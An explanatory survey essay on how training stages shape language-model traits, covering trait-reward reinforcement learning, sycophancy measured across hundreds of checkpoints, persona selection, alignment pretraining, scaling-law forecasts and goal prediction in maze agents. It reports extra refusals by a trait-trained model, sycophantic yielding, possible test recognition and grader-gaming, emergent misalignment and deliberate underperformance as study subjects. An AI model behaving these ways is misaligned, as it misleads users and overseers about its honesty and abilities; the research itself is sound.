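Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether practising on difficult conversations would improve the model whatever the grader rewarded. They trained a third model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model was significantly better on seven of them.

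This is the most informative experiment because it changes the covariance between frankness and reward but keeps the prompts the same. A frank answer and a pleasing one may both count as helpful, and then frankness gets no extra reward that would make it more common. The frank answer scores higher on the criteria for truthfulness.

The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Refusing can raise a safety score, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only questions that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, which means that refusals alone don't explain its gains.

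The model may also have scored higher because it had become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use inputs derived from real traffic, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of those 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. These evaluations may leave less room for improvement, or recognising tests may account for part of the larger gain. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out the second explanation.

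Another possibility is that the model learned what such graders reward instead of becoming more honest. Teaching copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as in the o3 experiments, could help distinguish these explanations.

### Resistance to later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training with a prompt telling each model to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not just become harder to influence in general.

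They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which often causes emergent misalignment. A model from before reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on the misalignment test, and the trait-trained model lost 0.08. On health questions, where the new training directly rewarded bad answers, the losses were 0.35 and 0.31. But the comparison leaves out the standard baseline. The researchers acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, and the same would presumably apply to bad behaviour.

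### How close this comes to design

Biderman and colleagues' standard for design requires a procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance. OpenAI's researchers chose the traits in advance, and their control with a different reward is good evidence that the reward caused the improvement. They also expected the improvement to spread beyond the training data, because scores on different alignment evaluations tend to rise and fall together across OpenAI's models. That tendency is weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.107 between evaluations, and the researchers could not have used it to predict which evaluations would improve or by how much.

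The result's reliability is less certain because the error bars in the study reflect variation between samples, not between training runs. Repeated runs would be especially useful because the trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, even though the researchers had replaced some of its standard training data with conversations about good conduct. The new data may have helped, or the two runs may have differed for some other reason.

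Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate OpenAI's results with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not released its data. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour in subject areas left out of training, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model more resistant to harmful personas. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried.

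They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve. The covariance relation fits both explanations. A model that already shows a trait in 95% of attempts has a q(1 − q) of 0.0475, less than a fifth of the value at 50%, so the same difference in reward changes the trait's frequency much more slowly. And if the conversations are too easy, all attempts at a prompt earn similar scores, which leaves almost no difference for training to reinforce. Training on harder conversations, where the newer models sometimes fail, would test these explanations. If the models then produced both good and bad attempts and the grader scored them differently, but the improvement still did not spread to other subjects, the cause would have to be how those models generalise.

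## How pretraining and post-training together shape a trait: the case of sycophancy

OpenAI's researchers made good traits more common by changing the reward late in training. How much such a change can do depends on how much of a trait earlier stages have already set. Sycophancy is useful for studying this because a tester can provoke it at almost any checkpoint. A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to match a user's opinion or in response to pushback, though the user has offered no new evidence.

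People usually blame sycophancy on post-training because it rewards agreement. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested this on 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. They came from ten model families, including Olmo, Apertus, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon, and belong to 30 lineages, each running from a pretrained model (the "base") to one released model.

### Planting the first answer

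If a tester lets each checkpoint answer and then pushes back, the checkpoints may start from different answers. Huang and Cai therefore wrote the first answer themselves:

1. They showed the model a short first-person story and asked whether the act was morally wrong or acceptable. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.
2. They inserted a reply from the assistant giving a verdict, and ran every story once with each verdict.
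3. They added a user message. Sometimes the user stated the opposite opinion, sometimes the user only asked something like "Are you sure?", and sometimes the message was neutral.
4. They asked for the verdict again and recorded the probabilities of the two possible words.

For an opposing opinion, the amount of yielding is

P(flip after the opposing opinion) − P(flip after the neutral message)

The neutral message is needed because weak models abandon a verdict even when given no reason to. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral message.

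A model might also flip only because it repeats the last verdict word it read. To check this, the researchers worded each opinion in two ways, such as "acceptable" and "not wrong". A model that only repeated words would flip after one wording and not the other. Early in midtraining, Olmo 3 flipped 95% of the time after one wording and 87% after the other, so it was responding to the opinion.

### Amount and pattern

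Huang and Cai ran 240 stories and distinguished the amount of sycophancy from its pattern. The amount is how much the model yields on average over all the stories. The pattern, which they call the "item map", is how much it yields on each one. The invented figures below show why both matter.

| Story | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
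| Leaving a party without a goodbye | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Keeping extra change from a shop | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Missing a friend's wedding for work | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Models A and B are equally sycophantic on average but fail on different stories. Model C is half as sycophantic as A, with the same pattern across stories. Someone who tracked only the average during training would see no change if A turned into B.

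To compare a checkpoint's pattern with the released model's, Huang and Cai first had to allow for verdicts that flip easily with or without pressure. They predicted the released model's pattern from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added the checkpoint's own pattern and measured how much the prediction improved on stories they had held back:

score = 1 − (squared error with the pattern) / (squared error without it)

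If adding the pattern cuts the error from 100 to 85, the score is 0.15. A score of 0 means that the checkpoint's pattern does not reduce the error, and the released model scores 1 when it predicts itself.

### What each stage contributed

Sycophancy rose at different points in training in different models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as midtraining introduced data containing instructions. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon was already sycophantic at its first public checkpoint and showed no sustained trend after that. In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0, sycophancy stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

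Later training stages could increase or decrease sycophancy. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the pretrained and released models was 0.11, and some models became less sycophantic. In most of these lineages, post-training therefore adjusted sycophancy that was already present after pretraining.

The pattern developed differently. In all three of these models, it scored at most 0.15 throughout pretraining, even when the amount was large. Post-training then wrote most of it, as the scores for the two assistant versions of the smaller Olmo 3 show:

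| Checkpoint | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| After preference training | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Released model | 1 | 1 |

The post-training stage responsible for the pattern varies between models. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of it in the Think model, while preference training added much of it in the Instruct model. In the largest OLMo 2 model, most of it appeared only during reinforcement learning.

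Most models had no settled pattern for post-training to replace. In the Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families, one pretraining checkpoint's pattern barely predicted the next one's, with median scores between 0.01 and 0.13. The exception was K2-Horizon, whose pattern was stable during midtraining, with median scores of 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.43 for the larger. Yet that pattern predicted little of the pattern in the released model, and too few of K2-Horizon's late checkpoints are public to show how the change happened.

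The low pretraining scores exclude whatever a checkpoint's answers without pressure already predict. For Olmo 3 and another model, Tülu 3, those answers alone sometimes explained 30 to 45% of the variation in the final pattern. Pretraining therefore helps determine where a released model will yield, but it doesn't reveal the additional effect of pressure on each story.

### Models that share a base

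Several developers have built assistants on Meta's Llama 3.1, so these assistants can be compared with pretraining held fixed. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. When a user disagreed with the planted verdict on the peanut story, the probability of a flip rose from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

Tülu 3 also started from that base. Its checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 against its final pattern, while the highest score among the other assistants was 0.19. This difference matters when choosing which questions to test. For the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which pressure had the most effect. A list made from the model's previous stage was 90% correct, one made from another assistant with the same base was 50% correct, and a random list would be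 20% correct.

Post-training does not always rewrite the pattern. Five versions of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and for these the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. The range fell to 0.05–0.76 when the researchers used the models' chat format instead of plain speaker labels, so this exception is less well supported than the main result. Reinforcement learning alone may change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does.

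These comparisons show where the change occurs but not what causes it, because public models differ in several ways at once. Huang and Cai's error bars also leave out variation between training runs, so part of each pattern may be due to the random seed.

### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give pretraining a larger role. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In its strictest form, the idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

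P(character | training answers) ∝ P(character) × P(training answers | character)

Suppose that after pretraining the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a frank adviser rather than a people-pleaser, and that a people-pleaser would be twice as likely to give each of the answers used in fine-tuning. Ten such answers multiply the odds of a people-pleaser by 1,024, which makes them about 10 to 1 in its favour. In this example, the model learned both characters, with all their other habits, during pretraining, and post-training only changed which was more likely. Marks and colleagues think this strict form of the account, in which post-training only selects among existing characters, is probably too strong.

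Several results fit this account, including the persona features behind emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned only from written statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for various traits, including sycophancy, from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the post-trained models. It concludes that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume", meaning the persona's strength.

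That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which found that pretrained models almost never changed their answers to follow a cue such as a suggested answer. Post-training amplified the internal direction for these biases three- to fivefold and also reoriented it. The low rate in pretrained models also seems to contradict Huang and Cai, but they planted an answer and measured shifts in probability, whereas the 2026 paper counted outright changes of answer.

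Another result suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, where heads meant a task Claude likes and tails meant a harmful one. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the pretrained version usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected what Claude wrote in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how complete their account is.

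Huang and Cai's result does not refute the persona selection model either. They tested how pretrained models continue a dialogue by default, which may blend many characters. If post-training picks one character from that blend, the pattern could change greatly even though pretraining supplied the character. The pretrained models also contained some hidden information about the final pattern. Reading their internal activity raised the score by 0.07 for the smaller Olmo 3 assistants and by up to 0.18 for others, but not enough to match the assistants' own later checkpoints.

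### Changing what pretraining text says about AI

Experiments that alter pretraining provide stronger evidence of its influence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in what their training text said about AI. For two of them, the researchers generated millions of documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. Only some of the questions matched situations in the documents.

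| Pretraining text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice on 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The effect of pretraining persisted through this post-training.

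But the order of the models changed after post-training, and the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. A higher rate before post-training therefore did not lead to a higher rate afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The error bars cover eight versions of the prompt, not repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

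Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that timing mattered more than in that study. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the training documents. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on them throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Both models then received the same fine-tuning.

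In moral dilemmas unlike anything the training had targeted, the model with early reflections put truthfulness and justice first, while the models with late reflections or none put learning and creativity first. The early model's advantage in avoiding risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points in smaller versions of the experiment to 19 at this size. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the best time to intervene may depend on the trait.

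The benefits of the early reflections also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on answers written in the voice of the same persona. When they used ordinary answers instead, the benefits shrank. A trait learned in pretraining may have little effect on the assistant unless later training connects the two.

### Biases that persist through fine-tuning

Pretrained social biases seem especially durable. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measured how strongly models preferred a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, to the same sentence calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2, most of the preference arose within the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages changed it little. The researchers then disrupted a post-trained model's processing of the sentence and restored it with internal activity copied from the pretrained model. This recovered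 the bias about as well as using the post-trained model's own activity.

They conclude that reducing bias effectively requires changes to pretraining. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because their main tests used ordinary sentences rather than an assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues observe that post-trained models continue non-dialogue text much as pretrained models do. A stereotype could therefore persist in such text even if the assistant no longer expressed it to users. Biderman and colleagues cite other evidence that pretrained bias survives fine-tuning, but they also warn that preference training can add the biases of the people who judge the answers.

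The most direct comparison of the two stages is an experiment on cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and separately on the other's, with three seeds per combination. They compared the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data 0.028.

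Comparing individual scenarios instead of averages gave 0.066 and 0.034. This appears to contradict Huang and Cai, who found different patterns in assistants with a shared base. But all these groupings are loose, and the two pretrained models also had different architectures. The studies also address different questions. Assistants from one base can be more alike than assistants from different bases and still yield to users on mostly different stories.

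### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Someone could apply Itzhak and colleagues' design to sycophancy, using two pretrained models, two complete post-training recipes and several random seeds. Models should group by base if pretraining determines their pattern of sycophancy, and by recipe if post-training does. If models with the same base and recipe differed from each other as much as from the other models, the pattern would be mostly due to chance.

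To test the persona selection model, researchers could prompt the pretrained model to play a timid assistant, a flatterer, a blunt doctor and other characters, and record each character's pattern of sycophancy. If post-training selects from these characters, one of them or a mixture should predict the released model's pattern much better than the pretrained model's default behaviour does. The researchers would have to choose the characters in advance, because one would match by luck if the list were long enough. A failure to find a match would count against selection only if the list covered the plausible characters and the pretrained model could play them convincingly.

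A third experiment would change the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, but with documents about assistants that give way to users on some subjects and stand firm on others. If, after identical post-training, the models yielded most on the subjects where the assistants in the documents gave way, that would be evidence that pretraining can determine which subjects a model yields on as well as how much it yields overall. If only the overall level changed, post-training would be the better place to look for the causes of particular failures.

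## Predicting behaviour before training is finished

These experiments would explain a trait only after someone had paid for the training runs. Developers would rather know the result in advance, and they can usually predict one property, the pretraining loss.

### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that forecasts the result of a large training run from many small ones. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models:

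L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because even perfect knowledge of a language does not determine the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

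Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of a published graph and estimated the constants again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53, which means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8%. The DeepMind team used its results to plan a much larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per weight. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.97, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. This is a long extrapolation, because the runs behind the formula went up to only about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens.

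Forecasts of this kind are usually within a few per cent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the formula on several hundred runs from an earlier study. Its average error was 0.8% within the range of the fitted runs, 1.5% for larger models, 2.0% for longer training and 2.5% for runs well beyond both limits. The errors grew where model size and data were badly out of proportion, because the formula assumes that extra data lowers the loss of a small model exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau and colleagues therefore gave the two terms a shared exponent, k:

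L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the original formula. The change cut the error to 0.5% for larger models and 0.9% for longer training, but it made little difference for runs well beyond both limits.

### From loss to test scores

A developer cannot tell from a predicted loss of 1.97 whether the model will solve a mathematics problem or agree with a user's mistake. The loss is an average over every token, so the few tokens that determine these behaviours hardly affect it. In the formal logic experiment, two models with almost the same loss had very different test scores.

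One alternative is to forecast test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion weights. When they kept the ratio of tokens to weights fixed, accuracy on many popular benchmarks followed

−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation and Q is accuracy, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Suppose accuracy is 40% with one budget and 50% with ten times as much. Then −ln Q falls from 0.916 to 0.693, or by a factor of 0.756. Another tenfold increase should multiply it by 0.756 again, which gives 0.524 and an accuracy of 59%.

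The researchers fitted this formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. Performance on the others got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on the set-up. For example, scores on one test of common sense improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another, which, among other differences, offered fewer answer choices.

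Both results can be right. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-established benchmarks, used a consistent training recipe and extrapolated by only a small factor beyond their data. They also fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. The formula therefore describes how a skill improves once models have begun to acquire it, and is much less useful for predicting when they will begin.

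### Are sudden abilities real?

For dangerous abilities, the time of first appearance matters most, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be an illusion created by the choice of metric, such as all-or-nothing scoring of long answers.

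*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems in Korean. Scores were close to zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations, then rose sharply above that level. Yet a trend line fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. The paper attributes the failed prediction to errors that had accumulated over the earlier steps.

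Some jumps remain with a better metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even when measured with a continuous metric.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third account, in which the probability that a training run learns a skill may change smoothly with model size. In its experiments on toy models and partly reinitialised language models, some random seeds produced a jump as models grew and others produced steady improvement, even with the same data and settings. The models fell into clusters according to whether they had learned the skill, and these clusters were visible even in continuous measures.

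Suppose this probability is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 75% chance of seeing the skill absent up to some size and present in every larger model. That size would look like a threshold, but where it fell would depend on luck.

The dispute about metrics matters less for safety than it may seem. If an attack needs ten steps without a mistake, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of success from 11% to 60%. The victim faces that jump in risk whichever metric researchers use, but tracking the reliability of each step helps them see it coming. The nearest equivalent for a trait is the probability a model gives to a dishonest answer, which researchers can measure long before the model gives one. They would still have to choose the right inputs, since the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large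 Language Models* (2025) warns that the link between loss and ability can break down completely out of distribution.

### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Memorisation is a more exact target for prediction, because researchers can check whether a model reproduces a passage word for word. Partly trained versions of a large model predict what it will memorise better than smaller models do, but the researchers who compared them in 2023 judged the method insufficient. Other researchers have replicated the work, but Biderman and colleagues still list the question as open.

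A forecast of which sequences a model will memorise must miss very few, because a developer would want to use it to remove private information from the training data. If a model will memorise 10,000 sequences out of a million, a forecast that it will memorise none is 99% accurate but useless for this purpose. A forecast that finds 90% of the memorised sequences still leaves 1,000 in the data.

A partly trained model cannot have memorised text it has not yet been trained on. Models tend to memorise more of what they see late in training, so an early checkpoint is least useful for predicting memorisation of the text most at risk. A later checkpoint would be more informative, but by then the developer has paid for most of the run.

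### Two goals in a maze

None of these forecasts is about what goal a system will pursue. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents much like the one that ran past the coin. Each agent was a small network that saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and learned by reinforcement learning to reach an object, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Of the 298 agents, some trained on one goal and others on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward.

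The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The training reward did not determine what an agent should do when faced with, say, a blue cross and a red diamond.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, each object has a value score V, and the agent chooses A over B with probability

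P(A over B) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

An agent's 24 scores can therefore summarise all 276 choices. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time.

The scores also reflected the agents' training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

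### The latent policy gradient

To predict the scores of an agent nobody has trained, Brown and Young developed the latent policy gradient. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden, or "latent", variables and simulates how reinforcement learning would change them. If there is no second object in the maze and training continues until the variables settle, their equations reduce to a short rule. Training on goal g changes the score of any object x to

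V_new(x) = V_old(x) + [1/τ − V_old(g)] × s(x, g)/s(g, g)

The constant τ, estimated as 0.698, limits the goal's own score to a maximum of 1/τ, or 1.43. The similarity s(x, g) determines how much of the rise spreads to x. The similarity is the sum of four fitted numbers, one for each pairing of a feature of x with a feature of g.

Take an agent that trains on red crosses, with all scores starting at zero. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 12.57. A blue cross has a similarity to it of 7.87, and a red diamond 3.66. The predicted scores are therefore

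blue cross: 1.43 × 7.87/12.57 = 0.90

red diamond: 1.43 × 3.66/12.57 = 0.42

and the Boltzmann rule gives the blue cross a probability of e^0.90/(e^0.90 + e^0.42), or 62%. This agent should mostly follow shape. For an agent that trains on red diamonds, the same calculation gives a red plus sign a 61% chance against a blue diamond, so that agent should mostly follow colour. Brown and Young saw this difference in their real agents.

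The term in square brackets accounts for how an old goal can interfere with a new one. After training on red crosses, a red ring already has a score of 0.35. Training on red rings then has to add only 1.08 instead of 1.43, so the agent learns less about rings. The rule closely resembles a 1970s model of how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward, and that model predicts the same effect.

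### How accurate the forecasts were

The full method has 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. The table shows its average error on agents it was not fitted to. An error of 0 would be a perfect forecast. In the second test, Brown and Young fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training, then used them to make predictions for agents with two.

| Forecast | Randomly held-out pipelines | Two-stage pipelines |
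|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last training stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradient | 0.153 | 0.185 |

Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092. On the data used for fitting, the latent policy gradient identified the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when the analysis included only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects.

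The second test is more impressive because it required predictions about a kind of pipeline that was not in the fitted data. Both tests show that a forecast needs the whole training history, not just the last stage. The evidence that order matters is weaker. In the first test, ignoring order raised the error by less than the margin of uncertainty, although Brown and Young found individual cases where swapping the two stages changed an agent's values considerably. They trained each agent with only one seed. A preference for shape over colour is also typical of the kind of image network they used.

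The study makes some progress on the problem, raised by the coin agent, of predicting which rule a network will learn most easily. Brown and Young measured how strongly each feature attracts one kind of network, then used the measurements to predict behaviour with new combinations of features. But they still had to train many agents first, and the method cannot predict how strongly a feature absent from their data would attract the network.

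### Would this work for language models?

The maze study is the first worked example for a research agenda called Developmental Cognitive Interpretability. Its aim is to describe an AI system in terms of goals, beliefs and similar variables, and to predict how training will change them. The agenda rests on four assumptions:

1. Behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs has some structure.
2. A small number of interpretable variables can capture that structure.
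3. Information about training is enough to predict how those variables will change.
4. Rules learned from some systems also hold for similar systems with new pipelines, in new situations.

Reasonable evidence supports the first assumption in language models. For example, training a model on bad car advice makes it harmful in fairly consistent ways on other subjects. But behaviour can depend on incidental details. One model's preference for wolves nearly disappeared without the usual opening instruction.

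The persona features that can cause or suppress emergent misalignment support the second assumption. Sycophancy fits it less well, because different assistants give in on different stories, which a single score would not show. Brown and Young also knew from the start that colour and shape were the relevant features, whereas nobody has a list of the relevant features for the situations a language model may encounter.

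No one has directly tested the third and fourth assumptions in language models. Scaling laws support the third only for loss. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that traits are harder to predict, because two of their models swapped rank after post-training. Unless this was chance, a forecast that assumed early values would not change would have ranked them wrongly. Samyani and Jozdien's training in beneficial traits bears on the fourth assumption. It worked well on one open model and much less well on others, so rules learned from one model family may need adjusting for another.

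### Training one model to predict another

A neural network could also do the forecasting. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) set out a plan for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, to train a model that answers questions about another model's behaviour, such as "In what situations does this model deliberately underperform?"

The plan turns each question into a short program that runs an experiment on the "subject" model. The program can prompt the subject, alter its internal activity or fine-tune it, and then records the result. Transluce aims to collect about 100,000 programs, based on experiments in published papers, and to run each on about 10,000 inputs. The oversight model would learn to predict each recorded result from the code and the earlier results. A program may be a poor copy of the paper's experiment, but its recorded result is still what happened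 when it ran.

The oversight model can also learn to predict causes from effects when a record lists the effects first. One program fine-tunes the subject on a dataset and checks whether some behaviour appears in less than 1% of the training examples but more than 30% of answers to other questions. It prints these two results first and the dataset last, so the oversight model has to predict what innocent-looking data would cause that side effect. A person could then test the prediction by running the program on the suggested data. Researchers might use such a model to search deliberately for effects like emergent misalignment.

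This was still a plan when Steinhardt published it in July. The first stage is to train models with 1 to 8 billion weights on single tasks, using about 10,000 examples. The second is to train on about 100 tasks at once and check whether practice on some helps with others. The third is to test whether larger models can do new tasks without special training, and the last two add reinforcement learning. Transluce has listed the improvements it expects at each stage, so outsiders can tell if the plan is failing.

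The latent policy gradient starts from a training pipeline and uses 57 constants that a person can inspect. Transluce's model would have billions of weights and would need an existing subject model. It might predict how more fine-tuning would change that model, but not what a new pretraining run will produce.

### Is a forecast enough without an explanation?

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained on public checkpoints to predict accuracy on 66 tasks without assuming a particular formula. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard type of scaling law. The network's forecasts come without an explanation, but a developer deciding whether to continue a run might reasonably care only about their accuracy.

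Biderman and colleagues want more than curves fitted to past results, and compare AI with the physics of a thrown tennis ball. The equations for the ball's path follow from a theory of forces that also applies to much else.

A scaling law can predict the loss well and still be a poor guide to what developers should change. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the DeepMind team's original constants were wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. But the original constants imply that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, and the corrected ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found a ratio of about 20 with each of three ways of counting the weights. Videau and colleagues report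 that at the largest scales, the ratio from their own formula differs from the older formula's by a factor of 100.

A network trained on measured trait rates learns to predict how models behave in tests. If future models behave better in tests than elsewhere, its forecasts could be accurate about tests and still give false reassurance. Running one of Transluce's programs can confirm that a dataset causes a side effect, but no number of runs can confirm that no such dataset exists. An unexplained forecast is good enough for choosing between familiar kinds of training run, where developers can soon check the outcome. For a new kind of run, they need some reason to think that the old pattern will continue, which is why work such as Trait Selection Decomposition tries to identify the pressures behind a change.

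### Choosing the share of women in generated images

Biderman and colleagues give an image generator that should match labour statistics as an example of an unsolved design problem. If, say, 30% of engineers are women, what share of the engineers in the training images should be women?

The share of women in a model's training images may not predict how often the model draws them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 training images of engineers show women, and that half of those are captioned "female engineer", while all the other images are captioned "engineer". Only 15 of the 85 images captioned "engineer" show women, so a model that copied its data perfectly would draw a woman for about 18% of requests for "an engineer", rather than 30%.

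Suppose the model also favours typical images, and this squares the odds. The odds that an engineer in the output is a woman then fall from 15/70, or 0.214, to 0.046, and women's share falls to about 4%. To raise that share to 30%, the developer would need women to make up about 57% of the engineers in the training images.

This calculation is easy only because the example specifies both effects. In a real generator they could differ between professions, and nobody knows how to predict them from the data. Biderman and colleagues cite controlled experiments on image classifiers in which bias grew mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the classifier was supposed to learn. Bias also grew with the model's capacity and overconfidence. It is unclear whether the same holds for models that generate images.

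A developer could train several generators with different shares of women, plot the results and read off the share that gives 30%. That would be expensive, and the developer would have to repeat it for each profession. The answer might also change if the next model had a different size, captions or post-training.
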